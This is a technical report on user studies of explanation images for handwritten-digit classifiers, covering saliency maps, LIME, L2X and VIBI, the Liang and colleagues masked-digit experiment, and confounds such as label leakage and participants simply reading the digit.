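# User Studies of Explanation Images for Handwritten-Digit Classifiers

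## What is shown to people, and what are they asked to do?

A handwritten-digit classifier is a program that takes a picture of a single digit and outputs one of the ten numerals. Most are neural networks, which compute their answers from many thousands of learned numbers, and nobody can find the reason for an answer just by reading those numbers. Researchers have therefore devised explanation images, which are pictures meant to show a person why the classifier gave its answer. Some are heatmaps of the digit, some hide all but a few of its pixels, and some consist of other digits from the training data. Only experiments with people can show whether someone who looks at such a picture can then predict what the classifier will do.

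These studies usually use MNIST, a public set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training a classifier and 10,000 for testing it. American census workers and high-school students wrote the digits on forms. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, and shows a white digit on a black background. Every digit was shrunk to fit a 20-by-20 box and centred in the frame, so a typical image is mostly background. Background pixels have the value zero, which causes problems discussed below.

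Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, trained a typical small classifier on these images. It is a convolutional network: the early layers slide small filters over the picture and respond to local patterns such as edges, pooling steps keep the strongest response in each neighbourhood, and three further layers combine the responses into ten numbers, one for each digit. These are the class scores, written S₀ to S₉. A last step called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one,

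$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k},$$

and the digit with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. On the test images the network was right 99.04 percent of the time.

Handwritten digits are convenient for studies of explanation because the images are tiny, a network trains on them quickly, and anyone who can read numerals can take part. Researchers can therefore recruit participants online and don't need specialists such as radiologists. But people and classifiers both make so few mistakes that it is hard to test whether an explanation helps. People misread about 1.5 percent of the images in the harder of the two collections behind MNIST, and the best networks misclassify well under 1 percent of the test set. A classifier with 99.04 percent accuracy makes 96 mistakes in 10,000 images, so a participant who sees 20 images drawn at random has about a four in five chance of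 seeing no mistakes. Participants can also name the classifier's answer almost every time by reading the digit and ignoring the explanation.

So the interesting images are the ambiguous ones. Suppose someone writes a 9 in a hurry and leaves the loop open at the top, with a gap two or three pixels wide between the left-hand stroke and the stem. It could be a 4, and the classifier answers "4" with a probability of 0.60, against 0.39 for "9". This invented example is useful because the displays treat the gap very differently.

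### One doubtful digit, seven displays

The first display is the gradient saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) described in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their reasoning starts from a simple case. If a class score were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel mattered. A deep network does not compute a weighted sum, but near any one image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score. For a greyscale image the map is

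$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|,$$

where x_ij is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. A pixel is bright in the map if a tiny change in its value would move the score for class c a lot. The computation takes a single backward pass through the network.

On the doubtful digit, the map for "4" may well highlight the gap, even though the pixels there are black, because ink there would count against a 4. The map shows absolute values, which discard the sign, so the viewer can see that the gap is influential but not whether ink there would count for or against a 4. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that the sign is worth keeping for MNIST, where the ink is always white, so a positive derivative always means that more ink would favour the class. For photographs, where an object may be lighter or darker than its surroundings, they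 got clearer pictures from absolute values.

It also matters which number one differentiates. Simonyan and colleagues work with the raw score S₄. If one differentiates the probability P₄ instead, and nearly all the probability lies on "4" and "9", the softmax formula gives approximately

$$\frac{\partial P_4}{\partial x_{ij}} \approx P_4 P_9\left(\frac{\partial S_4}{\partial x_{ij}} - \frac{\partial S_9}{\partial x_{ij}}\right).$$

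This is a map of what separates a 4 from a 9, which is arguably what a puzzled viewer wants. But the factor in front scales the whole map, and when the classifier is almost certain, P₉ is close to zero and the map fades out. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, saw this kind of fading with a small MNIST network. They explained ten images of the digit 0, five with the highest probability for the right answer and five with the lowest, and the gradient maps for the confident ones were blank. Such a blank map means only that small changes to the image have no effect, and is not evidence that the pixels were irrelevant.

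Gradient times input is the next display, and it is what its name suggests. In the notation of Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, it is

$$e(x) = x \odot \nabla_x f(x),$$

where f is the output under explanation and the circled dot means that each pixel's value multiplies its own derivative. The motive is again the weighted sum: if a score is the sum of weights times pixel values, then weight times value is exactly what a pixel contributes. The result tends to look much cleaner than the plain gradient, with the digit standing out against an empty ground.

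Part of that cleanliness is arithmetic. A background pixel has the value zero, and zero times any derivative is zero, so the map is blank wherever the background is zero, however sensitive the classifier may be to ink there. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white ground, which such a map could never highlight if black has the value 0. They add that an edge in the finished picture may come from the original image and not from the gradient at all. On the doubtful digit the effect is drastic. The gap is the one feature that separates the two readings, and gradient times input cannot mark it. (If the program rescales the pixels before the network receives them, so that black is no longer zero, the background reappears. Two studies that both report using "gradient times input" may thus have shown people rather different pictures.)

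The problem arises because, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes, the method implicitly treats zero as a missing feature, so it cannot distinguish a missing feature from a real one whose value is zero. The empty gap in a 4 is a real feature of this kind. Integrated gradients, a related method that averages the derivatives along a path from a baseline image to the actual one, copes better with confident classifiers but has the same problem when the baseline is black, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) observes. One remedy is to use a variety of images from the dataset as baselines. Lelièvre and Chen (2024) did this in *Integrated Gradient Correlation* with an MNIST network that was over 99 percent accurate, and in their maps of individual 4s, the space between the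 top branches counts strongly in favour of "4".

SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint, that gradient maps look like static. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative jumps about over distances too small for the eye to notice, so that its value at one exact image means little. Their method adds random noise to the image, computes a map, repeats this n times and averages the maps:

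$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big).$$

For photographs, they chose noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 samples. The map for the doubtful digit would be softer, with any response around the gap merged into a blob. It would now describe a set of noisy copies of the image, some of which the classifier might classify as a 9.

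*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method that needs no derivatives. The program cuts the image into patches and makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches switched off. It runs the classifier on every copy, then fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from which patches were on. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit. The fitted weights are the explanation. For a picture as small as a digit, the patches can be single pixels. Ahern and colleagues show a LIME map of one handwritten 3 in which green and red mark pixels whose presence or absence supports the answer "3".

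The colour used for a switched-off patch can change LIME's explanation, even when the classifier and the digit stay the same. Ribeiro and colleagues use grey. Painting the doubtful digit's gap grey would partly close the loop and presumably lower the score for "4", so LIME would give the gap patch a positive weight for "4". If a programmer chose black instead, which seems natural for MNIST, switching off the gap would change nothing and its weight would be close to zero. The two explanations would contradict each other about the gap, which is the one place that matters.

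A masked digit is a digit image in which only the selected pixels or patches remain visible. Ribeiro and colleagues display their photographs this way, greying out all but the best-supported patches, and other programs learn to choose the pixels themselves. A masked version of the doubtful digit might keep the crossbar and the two upper ends of the strokes. If the hidden part is black, the viewer cannot tell whether the space between those ends was empty in the original or has been hidden, the same ambiguity that a pixel value of zero creates for the classifier.

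All of these displays belong to one input. A class-level image belongs to a whole class. Ahern and colleagues build theirs, called NormLIME, from many LIME explanations: they gather the explanations of all images that the classifier labelled, say, "4", and give pixel i the importance

$$\mathcal{S}_4(i) = \frac{1}{|E_4(i)|}\sum_{w \in E_4(i)} \frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w \rVert_1},$$

where E₄(i) is the set of those explanations that use pixel i, w is the list of weights in one explanation and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their sizes. Because the average runs only over explanations that use the pixel, a pixel that matters rarely but heavily can still rank high. Lelièvre and Chen make class-level maps by another route, adding up how consistently each pixel's contribution goes with the true class across the dataset, and some of the strongest locations fall off the ink altogether, for instance in the centre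 of the 0 and inside the angle of the 7. Averages like these make sense for MNIST because the digits are centred. A cat can sit anywhere in a photograph. But the class-level image for "4" is the same picture whichever 4 goes in, and it cannot tell anyone that this particular 9 is about to pass for a 4.

The remaining display, example-based explanation, shows training images similar to the input instead of a heatmap. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, pair a network with a program that looks up nearest neighbours. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) explains that the search compares feature contributions, meaning each internal activation multiplied by its connection weight to the predicted class. The neighbours it finds are therefore images that the network puts in the same class for similar reasons. In one case from Keane and Kenny, a network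 took a 6 for a 0, and the neighbours were training images labelled "0" that look very much like cursive 6s, which makes the mistake seem more understandable. They also describe a correctly recognised 4 for which the critical region was the link across the top, which might have made it a 9 had it been present.

For the doubtful digit, the program would show a few training 4s whose strokes lean together, and the viewer would have to work out what they have in common. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) instead proposes choosing examples that represent their class well and that non-experts can interpret. With either method, the viewer can infer the classifier's answer from a row of 4s, whether or not the examples show the reason for it. This problem, called label leakage, can also affect several of the other displays.

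The pictures participants see also depend on how researchers turn numbers into colours. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, which affects about eight pixels in a digit image, because a few extreme pixels would otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. Raskutti and colleagues rescale every map to the same average and spread before plotting it. These choices are sensible, but participants who judge "the gradient method" are partly judging these choices too.

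### The questions put to participants

Researchers have asked people quite different questions about explanation images. The differences are clearest for the doubtful digit, which its writer meant as a 9 but the classifier classifies as a 4.

| Task | Question to the participant | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | What will the classifier answer? | 4 |
| Counterfactual simulation | What will it answer once the gap is full of ink? | Whatever the classifier answers on the altered image |
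| Judging the output | The classifier answered "4". Is that correct? | No |
| Rating | How good is this explanation, from 1 to 7? | None |
| Preference | Which of these two explanations is better? | None |

Forward simulation is the central task here. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as giving a person an explanation and an input and asking for the model's output, "regardless of the true output". If the classifier misreads a 9, a participant who answers "9" fails the test despite reading the digit correctly. Some experiments show participants the explanation for the image being tested. Others let them study explained examples, then test them on new images without explanations, which is harder and is a better test of whether they have learned how the classifier behaves.

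The term "counterfactual simulation" is used for two different tasks. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the participant sees the input, the output and an explanation, and says what must change for the classifier to give a different, desired answer. *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the reverse task, in which the experimenter states a change to the input and the participant predicts the change in the output. From here on, this report uses the term in the second sense. The second task is easier to score because the experimenter can make the change and run the classifier to get the correct answer.

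Judging whether an output is correct looks similar to forward simulation, and it is useful in its own right because catching mistakes is one of the main reasons people want explanations. But answers are scored against the true digit, which participants can usually read from the MNIST image themselves, so someone with no idea how the classifier works can do very well. Rating and preference tasks have no correct answers. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the forced choice between two explanations as a quantitative version of a basic face-validity test, which seems a fair description of what it can show.

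Doshi-Velez and Kim also sort evaluations into three levels by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. The explanations that human colleagues would give are an important baseline at this level. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay people can take part, which is cheaper and allows larger samples. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no participants and scores explanations by a formal proxy for quality. They think it is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model it is applied to.

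Every MNIST task in the table is at the middle level, which seems hard to avoid. Doshi-Velez and Kim give postal code sorting, which runs without human intervention, as an example of a system that needs no explanation. Digit reading stands in for tasks where someone would want to know the reason for an output, so applying a result from digits to those tasks requires further argument.

### Faithful and plausible

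An explanation image can be good because it is faithful or because it is plausible, and these two qualities have little to do with each other. Faithfulness is the degree to which the image reflects what the classifier actually used. Ribeiro and colleagues say that only the complete model could be entirely faithful, so they ask for local faithfulness, meaning agreement with the model's behaviour near the one input. Plausibility is the degree to which the image looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

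Suppose an experiment on the doubtful digit shows that adding ink in the gap at the top changes the answer from "4" to "9", while erasing bits of the stem hardly changes the scores. One heatmap colours the strokes evenly and leaves the background dark. Most people would probably accept it because it looks like a digit, yet it gives weight to the stem and none to the gap. A second heatmap has a blotch in the gap and some stray specks. It is more faithful to the classifier, but it does badly on visual coherence, one of the standards Smilkov and colleagues used to judge maps, which favours highlights on the object and not on the background. They also allow that scattered pixels that look random to people could be central to how a network decides, so even the specks may belong there.

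An explanation image can also be convincing but wrong. A highlighted gap will seem very convincing to anyone who has thought about how 4s and 9s differ. But another equally accurate network might tell the two digits apart mainly by the curve of the stem. For that network, the same highlight would be wrong, and people couldn't discover the error by looking at the image. Ahern and colleagues argue more generally that visual inspection alone is not a reliable way to evaluate such maps, since a map that looks reasonable may not reflect the model's behaviour.

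Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the classifier. Qi and colleagues use a deletion test, in which they remove the highest-scoring parts of an image one percent at a time, fill the holes with random noise and record how the model's confidence changes. If a map is faithful, confidence should drop early. On an MNIST digit, one percent is about eight pixels, roughly the size of the gap in the doubtful 9. The filling matters here too, because the gap is already black. Filling it with black would leave the image unchanged, and a faithful map would fail the test.

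## Can people name the classifier's answer from a few pixels of the digit?

The opposite of the deletion test is to keep only the highest-ranked pixels, black out the rest and record whether the classifier still gives the same answer. People can take this test too. A researcher shows someone a masked digit with, say, 25 of its 784 pixels visible and asks what the classifier answered for the whole image. This is a variant of forward simulation in which the participant sees the explanation instead of the full digit.

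Only one published experiment seems to have tested this with a digit classifier. In *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020) compared nine ways of choosing the pixels, including gradient maps and LIME. The experiment grew out of work on a different family of methods, in which a neural network learns to choose the pixels.

### How a network learns to choose

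Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a method of this kind under the name L2X. For digits, they cut each image into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, and a network, the explainer, has to keep four of them. The four should be the ones that reveal most about the classifier's answer. To make "most" precise, write x for the image, t for its masked version and y for the classifier's answer. The mutual information between t and y is

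$$I(t;y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(t,y)}{p(t)\,p(y)}\right],$$

where E stands for the average over images. It is zero if the masked image reveals nothing about the answer. If the classifier chooses between two digits and gives each answer half the time, it can be at most one bit, the information in a coin toss. L2X looks for the explainer that makes I(t;y) as large as possible. Since y comes from the classifier, training needs no true labels, and an ideal explainer for a bad classifier would keep the patches behind its mistakes.

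Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a real network, because that would take the exact probability of each answer given any possible set of visible patches. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second network, the approximator, which receives only the masked image and outputs its own probabilities q(y|t) for the classifier's answer. Then

$$I(t;y)=\mathbb{E}[\log p(y\mid t)]+\text{const}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\log q(y\mid t)]+\text{const}.$$

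The constant depends only on how often the classifier gives each answer, so the choice of patches doesn't affect it. The inequality holds because no predicted probabilities can score better on average than the true ones. Better predictions from the approximator therefore raise the lower bound on the mutual information.

Training has one awkward step. Keeping or hiding a patch is a yes-or-no choice, which has no derivative, and there are 211,876 ways to keep four patches out of 49. L2X gets round this with a soft choice. The explainer gives each patch i a probability p_i, the program adds random noise G_i to its logarithm, and a softmax turns the results into

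$$C_i=\frac{\exp\{(\log p_i+G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_j\exp\{(\log p_j+G_j)/\tau\}}.$$

Chen and colleagues set τ, the "temperature", to 0.1. At this low value, one of the 49 numbers is usually near 1 and the rest are near 0. The program makes four such draws and keeps the largest value for each patch, which gives a mask with about four patches switched on (fewer if two draws land on the same patch). It multiplies the image by this mask, passes the result to the approximator, compares the approximator's probabilities with the classifier's, and adjusts the explainer and approximator together to shrink the difference. After training, only the explainer is needed. It scores all the patches of a new digit in a single pass, and the program shows the top four.

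Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a classifier that separated 3s from 8s with 99.7 percent accuracy on 1,984 test images. When given only the four patches L2X chose, the classifier repeated its original answer for 95.8 percent of the images. They reported no human accuracy for digits, listing it as "NA" in their results table. They did test people on film reviews, where participants judged a review's tone from ten words picked by L2X and agreed with the classifier 84.4 percent of the time.

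Bang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, objected that L2X rewards informative explanations but not brief ones. Their method, VIBI, has the same two networks and the same soft choice, but maximises

$$I(t;y)-\beta\,I(x;t).$$

The new term measures how much of the original image remains in the masked one, and β sets its weight. With β = 0, VIBI is L2X. Training replaces I(x;t) with a simpler penalty, the divergence between the explainer's patch probabilities for this image and a fixed set of probabilities used for every image. The argument for this swap is weak. Bang and colleagues show that I(x;t) is at most I(x;z) + H(x), where z records which patches the explainer selected and H(x) is the total information in the image. But I(x;t) can never exceed H(x) anyway, so the bound adds nothing. The penalty is probably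 better seen as a practical way to discourage unnecessary variation in which patches the explainer selects.

Seeing a few pixels may help, though not reliably, and the match rates Bang and colleagues report are for networks, not people. They used all ten digits and a classifier with 97 percent accuracy. With four patches visible, VIBI's approximator matched the classifier on 77.5 percent of images and L2X's on 65.0 percent. These figures fell to 70.1 and 51.1 percent with six patches, then rose to 93.3 and 83.5 percent with ten. VIBI's advantage at four patches also depended on β, since VIBI too scored 65.0 percent when β was 0.01 instead of 0.1. In the human part of the study, graduate students rated the digit explanations from 0 to 5 but did not name the classifier's answer.

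### Fifteen experts and 500 masked digits

Liang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, saw another weakness in L2X and VIBI. Explainer and approximator train together, so they can settle on a code in which the position of the mask gives away the answer, whatever the visible pixels contain. (In the MNIST experiments of *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), L2X could encode the prediction in a single selected feature.) Their remedy is a third network, which tries to predict the classifier's answer from the hidden pixels, while the explainer trains to make it fail. If u is the hidden part of the image, the objective becomes

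$$I(t;y)-I(u;y).$$

Their explainer also receives the classifier's answer as an input, which L2X and VIBI do not allow.

For the digit experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on 3s and 8s. It reached 99.89 percent accuracy, or about two mistakes in the 1,984 test images. Each method then kept 25 individual pixels of a digit, 3.2 percent of the image, and set the rest to black. The researchers drew 500 test images at random and invited 15 Tencent employees, all experts in machine learning, to classify the masked versions. Participants gave each image two scores between 0 and 1, one for "3" and one for "8", and the researchers rescaled each pair to add up to one. Scores of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, became 0.75 and 0.25.

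The rest of the procedure largely followed a test with film reviews in the same paper. The researchers shuffled the images from the different methods together, averaged several participants' answers and checked whether the average matched the classifier's answer on the full digit. They asked participants who could not tell to guess at random, so a method whose images were all illegible would score about 50 percent.

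The comparison included three other methods. SHAP estimates a pixel's average contribution over many combinations of visible pixels. CXPlain uses the true labels to help train an explainer. INFD disturbs the pixels with noise and uses regression to fit the change in the classifier's output. The middle column of the table gives the human result, and the last column shows how often the classifier gave the same answer for the masked digit as for the full one.

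| Method | People agree with the classifier | Classifier repeats its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 94.58% | 99.45% |
| CXPlain | 94.57% | 99.40% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 94.46% | 99.04% |
| Gradient | 94.37% | 98.19% |
| VIBI | 92.17% | 98.29% |
| SHAP | 87.75% | 92.74% |
| L2X | 86.58% | 91.38% |
| INFD | 84.33% | 89.62% |
| LIME | 70.29% | 80.37% |

With the better methods, people named the classifier's answer from 25 pixels more than 90% of the time.

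Liang and colleagues conclude from the human scores that their method "significantly outperforms baseline methods as well", but in their table gradient times input and CXPlain both score slightly higher. They offer a partial defence when discussing the machine scores, noting that CXPlain has the advantage of the true labels, and that the two gradient methods need access to the inside of the network and do worse on harder data. This would support the narrower claim that their method comes first among those that treat the classifier as a black box and use no labels.

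Even the narrower claim rests on small differences. The gap between first and third place is 0.12 percentage points, less than one image in 500. Liang and colleagues give no error margins for the human scores. Treating the 500 images as independent gives a standard error of about one point for a score near 94.5 percent, so the top four methods are statistically indistinguishable. By the same rough estimate, the 2.3-point lead over VIBI is about one and a half standard errors of the difference, which is suggestive at best. The bottom four methods trail by too much for chance to be a likely explanation.

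The rule about guessing also affects what the scores mean. If participants got every legible image right and tossed a coin for the others, LIME's 70.29 percent would mean that about 59 percent of its images were illegible, against 11 percent for the leading methods. A different rule can even reverse a ranking. In their test with film reviews, Bang and colleagues let participants answer "neutral" and counted this as a failure to match the classifier. VIBI scored 44.7 percent and L2X 35.6. Chen and colleagues had left neutral reviews out of the count. Doing the same with Bang and colleagues' published breakdown puts L2X ahead, by 65 percent to 57. Replacing each neutral answer with a coin toss, which is close to what Liang and colleagues asked for, also puts L2X ahead, by 58 to 56.

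Gradient times input may rank at the top partly because of how the masks work. It ignores a background of zeros, so all 25 of its pixels are visible ink, while the 25 chosen by other methods can include black background. This could be a real handicap with 3s and 8s. As Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) point out in *Hide&Seek*, the two digits differ in the arcs on the left side, which an 8 has and a 3 lacks. A mask can show an arc in an 8 but not the absence of one in a 3. Visible ink can't be the whole explanation, though, because people did just as well with the plain gradient, which can pick background pixels.

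### People and the classifier rank the methods alike

The methods rank in almost the same order in both columns of the table, with only the plain gradient and VIBI changing places. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical, is about 0.98 over the nine methods, although Liang and colleagues do not calculate it. In their film-review study, where 20 employees judged each review from ten words, one pair of neighbouring methods also changes places, and the correlation is again 0.98.

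Anyone who only wanted to rank these nine methods could therefore have run the classifier on the masked images, which takes almost no effort, instead of testing the 15 experts. The result also suggests that people and the network need similar information from a masked digit, presumably enough of the stroke where 3s and 8s differ.

The correlation compares averages over hundreds of images, so it does not show that the same images are hard for people and the classifier. Two readers with equal averages can fail on entirely different digits. People also did worse than the classifier with every method, by four points for the plain gradient and ten for LIME. The correlation also does not show that participants understood the classifier, which was so accurate that they only had to read the digit to name its answer.

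Another machine score in the same experiment follows the human results much less closely. Liang and colleagues trained a fresh network on each method's masked images and measured how often it recovered the original answer. INFD scored highest, at 99.95 percent, yet people matched the classifier on only 84.33 percent of its images, the second-lowest human score. Across the nine methods, the rank correlation between the network and human scores is only about 0.44. INFD's masks kept almost all the information needed to recover the answer, but a trained network could use it more reliably than people could. This matters for L2X and VIBI because their training rewards masks that an approximator can learn to read, and neither objective rewards masks for being legible to people. Liang and colleagues accept that the same is true of their own method, writing that "we are explaining the given model,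 not human".

Results for photographs are more mixed. In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) asked about 3,200 online workers to name the food or animal in a picture while a program revealed its pixels in order of importance, starting with 5 percent. They scored answers against the correct label, not the classifier's output. None of their four automated measures ranked the explanation methods exactly as people did. The measure most like the last column of the table gives the classifier only the top-ranked pixels. Its ranking differed from people's by one swapped pair of neighbours in each of two datasets. A measure that instead removes the top-ranked pixels matched people's results poorly. For food, people did best with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights large connected regions, but this measure ranked it last of five, behind a random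 choice of pixels.

Liang and colleagues also tested their digits by removing pixels, and the resulting ranking follows the human one almost as closely as the ranking from keeping pixels, with a correlation of about 0.97. So both kinds of test can predict human performance on digits. The difference between them may have more to do with photographs, where a network can rely on background or texture that people would not use. A correlation found for 3s and 8s is not a good reason to drop the human test elsewhere.

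### What has happened since

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 experiment on all ten digits or with people who are not machine-learning experts, though researchers still use the same images. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson and colleagues explain classifiers of 3s and 8s by marking the four most important patches of 3 by 3 pixels. They report that only their own method and one other, REAL-x, consistently mark the left-hand arcs, but they judged this by looking at the pictures themselves, without participants. Their method replaces hidden pixels with random draws from the data instead of black so that the pattern of blanks cannot reveal the answer, which would matter in a human test.

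Two other digit studies showed people the classifier's answer instead of asking them to name it. In a survey for *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018), participants compared heatmaps from two digit classifiers, with the predicted digit above each set, and said which classifier was more accurate. The 98 participants in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* saw an unfamiliar digit from the Kannada script, the classifier's answer and three training examples, and judged whether the answer was correct.

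The studies most similar to the masked-digit test use photographs. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), 62 people decided whether a face looked angry or happy while the visible share of pixels rose from 5 to 60 percent. Everyone got it right at 60 percent, so only the lower percentages could show a difference between the methods. In a test described in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants from 21 countries looked at heatmaps and said which class the model was focusing on. Every photograph contained at least two different objects. This improves on the design with 3s and 8s because participants who recognised everything in the picture still needed the heatmap to choose between the objects.

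One experiment did ask people to name a digit classifier's answer when it differed from the digit they could read themselves, though without any explanation image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, took 100 MNIST digits that a network misclassified after small, deliberate changes to the pixels. They asked 200 people to pick the network's answer from the digits other than the original. Of the participants, 89 percent did better than chance, and the group as a whole did better than chance on 73 percent of the images. These figures count participants and images that were above chance by any margin, so they are not accuracies and cannot be compared with the percentages in the table.

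*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) challenged this finding. Its reanalysis found that agreement between people and networks on such altered images was weak and varied widely across people and images. Where they did agree, people seemed to be making educated guesses, helped by superficial features of the images and the short list of possible answers. In new experiments that controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance.

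## Does a correct guess show that the explanation worked?

A participant can name the classifier's answer correctly without understanding anything about the classifier. They may have just read the digit, or the explanation image may have given them the answer without showing the evidence for it, which is called label leakage. Both raise the score, so a researcher can't tell from the score alone whether the participant understood the classifier.

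### Reading the digit

The classifier in the masked-digit experiment by Liang and colleagues was 99.89 percent accurate. In a random sample of 500 test images, the expected number of mistakes is therefore

$$500 \times (1 - 0.9989) = 0.55.$$

The classifier made about two mistakes on all 1,984 test images, and the chance that a random 500 includes neither is roughly 56 percent. So it was probably right about every digit in the experiment. Someone who saw the whole digits, ignored the classifier and read them correctly would have agreed with it on at least 498 of the 500.

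The participants were still reading digits, though seeing only 25 pixels of each made this harder. If the researchers had marked the answers against the true digits, without ever running the classifier on those images, no method's score could have changed by more than 0.4 percentage points, and most likely none would have changed at all. If they had kept the masks but swapped in an equally accurate classifier that relied on quite different strokes, the right answers would have been almost the same, and so would the scores. Since the scores would barely differ between two such different classifiers, they can't show that the participants understood either one.

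The picture changes if the researcher picks the images so that the classifier is often wrong. Let a be the share of images the classifier gets right and h the share the participant reads correctly. If there are only two digits and the two make their mistakes independently, they agree on a share

$$A = ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

of the images. The second term is there because, with two digits, a person and a classifier who are both wrong must have given the same answer. When a is 0.9989, A is practically equal to h, so the score measures reading. When a is 0.5, A is 0.5 whatever the value of h, and reading well earns nothing.

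| Participant | 500 random images of 3s and 8s | Half errors, two digits | Half errors, ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Reads every digit, knows nothing about the classifier | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Also foresees half of the classifier's errors | 99.9% | 75% | 75% |
| Foresees all of them | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the random sample, perfect knowledge of the classifier is worth about a tenth of a percentage point more than reading. In the balanced sets it is worth fifty points. (With ten digits, "foresees" means knowing which wrong digit the classifier will give, which is a good deal harder than sensing that something is off.)

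The table makes the balanced design look better than it is, because people's mistakes are not independent of the classifier's. Classifiers tend to misclassify badly written digits, and people misread some of those in the same way. A participant who misreads a sloppy 9 as a 4, as the classifier did, gets credit for predicting the classifier. Participants may therefore score above 50 percent just by reading the digits, and the only reliable way to measure that score is to test people on the same digits with no explanation.

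An accurate classifier may also make too few mistakes for a balanced test. At an error rate of 0.11 percent, a researcher would need over 225,000 images to collect 250 mistakes, but all of MNIST contains just under 14,000 3s and 8s. A balanced test therefore needs a weaker classifier, more classes or deliberately difficult digits. The small ten-digit network described at the start made 96 mistakes in 10,000 images, enough for a balanced set of 192.

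### A code in the mask

Label leakage is harder to notice because the explanation image really does help. In a method like L2X, one network chooses the visible pixels and a second network, trained alongside it, predicts the answer from the masked digit. If the first network may keep only one pixel, it can still work out which digit it is, because it receives the whole image. Training can then produce a code in which a visible pixel near the top left stands for 5 and one at the lower right stands for 2. The second network then names the digit almost every time from the pixel's position.

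The position of a single visible pixel is more than enough to identify the digit. Picking out one of ten digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information, while the choice of one position out of 784 can carry up to log₂ 784, or about 9.6 bits. *Have We Learned to Explain?* proves that if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and training penalizes every visible pixel, then the best solution shows at most one pixel per image. Successful training should therefore be expected to produce this kind of leakage, and a method that avoids it may do so only because its training went badly.

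L2X fixes the number of pixels it selects instead of penalizing each one, but the same thing can happen when that number is small. It multiplies the image by the mask, so a selected background pixel with the value zero looks the same as a hidden one. Its code therefore presumably uses pixels where the digit has ink, which still leaves dozens of positions to choose from.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* tested explanation methods on all ten MNIST digits, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For each method, the researchers chose the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5 percent of that of a network given the full images, which was 97.8 percent. For L2X, that setting showed a single pixel. L2X's own predictor identified the digit from that pixel 96.0 percent of the time, but an independent evaluator given the same masked images was correct 11.4 percent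 of the time. Answering "1" every time would give the same score, since 1,135 of the test images are 1s.

The independent evaluator, EVAL-X, is a network trained to name digits from images with a random half of the pixels hidden. Because the choice is random, the positions of the hidden pixels carry no information about the digit, and the network can learn only from the values of the visible ones. INVASE, another method that trains its two networks together, reached 93.1 percent accuracy with its own predictor but only 50.3 percent with EVAL-X. Accuracy fell less, from 93.8 to 86.7 percent, for the researchers' own method, REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random masks from the start.

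The 11.4 percent figure is probably a little too low. EVAL-X was trained on images with around 392 visible pixels and almost never on images with only one, so single-pixel images were far from its training data. The researchers checked it against separate networks trained for every possible combination of visible features, and the scores were close, but that test used artificial data with 11 features. A single inked pixel must carry some information about the digit, but hardly enough for 96 percent accuracy, and the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure.

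The one-pixel result shows that the training objective permits L2X to use a code, but not that every L2X mask is one. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, L2X had 25 pixels, so a code was much less necessary. The original classifier gave the same answer on 91 percent of the masked digits as it had on the full images. It had never trained with L2X and could not have learned its code, so those masks must have contained real pieces of 3s and 8s.

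Training a fresh network on the masked images doesn't solve this problem, because that network can also learn which patterns of visible pixels go with which answer. Liang and colleagues used such a network, which casts some doubt on their test. INFD came first in that test, perhaps because the network had learned those patterns.

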